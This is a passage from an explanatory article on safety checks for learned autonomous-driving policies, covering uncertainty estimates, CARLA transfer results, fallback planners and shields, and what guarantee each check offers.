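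The signal also controls exploration. When uncertainty is high, the policy chooses its actions less randomly, which Borhan and colleagues describe as cautious driving. But this makes the policy more cautious only if it already preferred the cautious action, such as braking. If it drives on with probability 0.7 and brakes with probability 0.3, making it less random could raise the probability of driving on to 0.95.

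The researchers trained the agent in one CARLA town, at night in heavy rain and dense fog, with moderate to heavy traffic, and tested it in two others.

| Test | Success (%) | Route completed (%) | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 91.2 | 94.1 | 0.000 |
| Town05, no further training | 100.0 | 94.6 | 0.000 |
| Town02, with the full transfer method | 85.0 | 84.1 | 0.005 |

The agent's perfect success rate in Town05, the zero-shot test, is encouraging. However, it succeeded less often in the town where it had trained, which suggests that the Town05 test was easier. The transfer method for Town02 adapts the agent to that town, so the result doesn't show how it would drive there before adapting. Training included rain and fog, so the table is better evidence about new towns than about new weather.

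Removing the ensemble raised the collision rate from 0.006 to 0.009 per km, or from about one every 170 km to one every 110 km. The ensemble therefore seems to have helped, although collisions this rare take a lot of driving to compare. It runs only during training, which keeps the finished system fast but means the car can't use disagreement between the networks to detect an unfamiliar street while driving.

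### Where the car can fall back to

Even a perfect alarm is useful only if the car has something safer to do. A robot arm can often stop safely, but a car in traffic may not be able to. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the first brakes as hard as it can because its policy has become uncertain. If the second driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the cars will collide, because they needed a gap of at least 25 metres. Stopping halfway through a left turn is also unsafe.

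A simple fallback controller isn't necessarily safer than the learned policy. On Interactive1k, Distelzweig and colleagues found that IDM, used as a planner, caused collisions in 11.1% of scenes with cautious traffic, compared with 5.1% for the PPO policy. A PPO agent that switched to IDM when uncertain in those scenes could therefore collide more often. The fallback needs testing in the situations that trigger it, where the learned policy is least reliable.

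False alarms add risk because they replace competent driving with a manoeuvre that has its own dangers. Adjusting a shield according to uncertainty can avoid abrupt switches. Li, Yu and colleagues tighten their barrier condition when their ensemble disagrees and relax it when the policy seems reliable. They argue that fixed switching thresholds depend too much on the scenario and on the value someone chooses. The adjustment should reduce needless braking in familiar traffic. But if the ensemble is confident but wrong, the shield relaxes when the car most needs it, so even the loosest setting has to be safe.

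### What each check can guarantee

The protection that a check offers depends on what is new about the situation.

| What is new | Shield | Switching or screening | Uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road layout | Works if the map and vehicle model are right | Rules can follow the new road but may get stuck | May raise an alarm |
| Other drivers | Works if they stay within the assumed behaviour | Works if the predictions are right | May miss drivers who look familiar but act differently |
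| Grip | Can approve a fatal action | Can do the same | May not react until the car starts to slide |
| Object missing from the input | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Only a shield can come with a proof, which covers any policy on any road as long as its assumptions hold. This makes shields the strongest of these checks for a new road layout. The probabilistic logic shields in some hierarchical agents give a weaker assurance because they don't always block unsafe actions. Switching to a fallback planner and using uncertainty estimates are supported only by test results, which apply to traffic like that in the tests.

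Combining the checks helps less if they share a weakness. A shield, a fallback planner and an ensemble that use the same list of objects will all miss a light pole that isn't on it. A separate sensor that detects any solid obstacle would add more protection than another check that uses the same list.

Monitoring the shield's assumptions directly would also help. A car can estimate its grip from how it responds to steering and braking. In Sahin and colleagues' simulations, an estimate within about 0.1 of the true friction was accurate enough. Assumptions about other drivers are harder to check, because the car may already be in the junction when it finds out that another driver won't yield.
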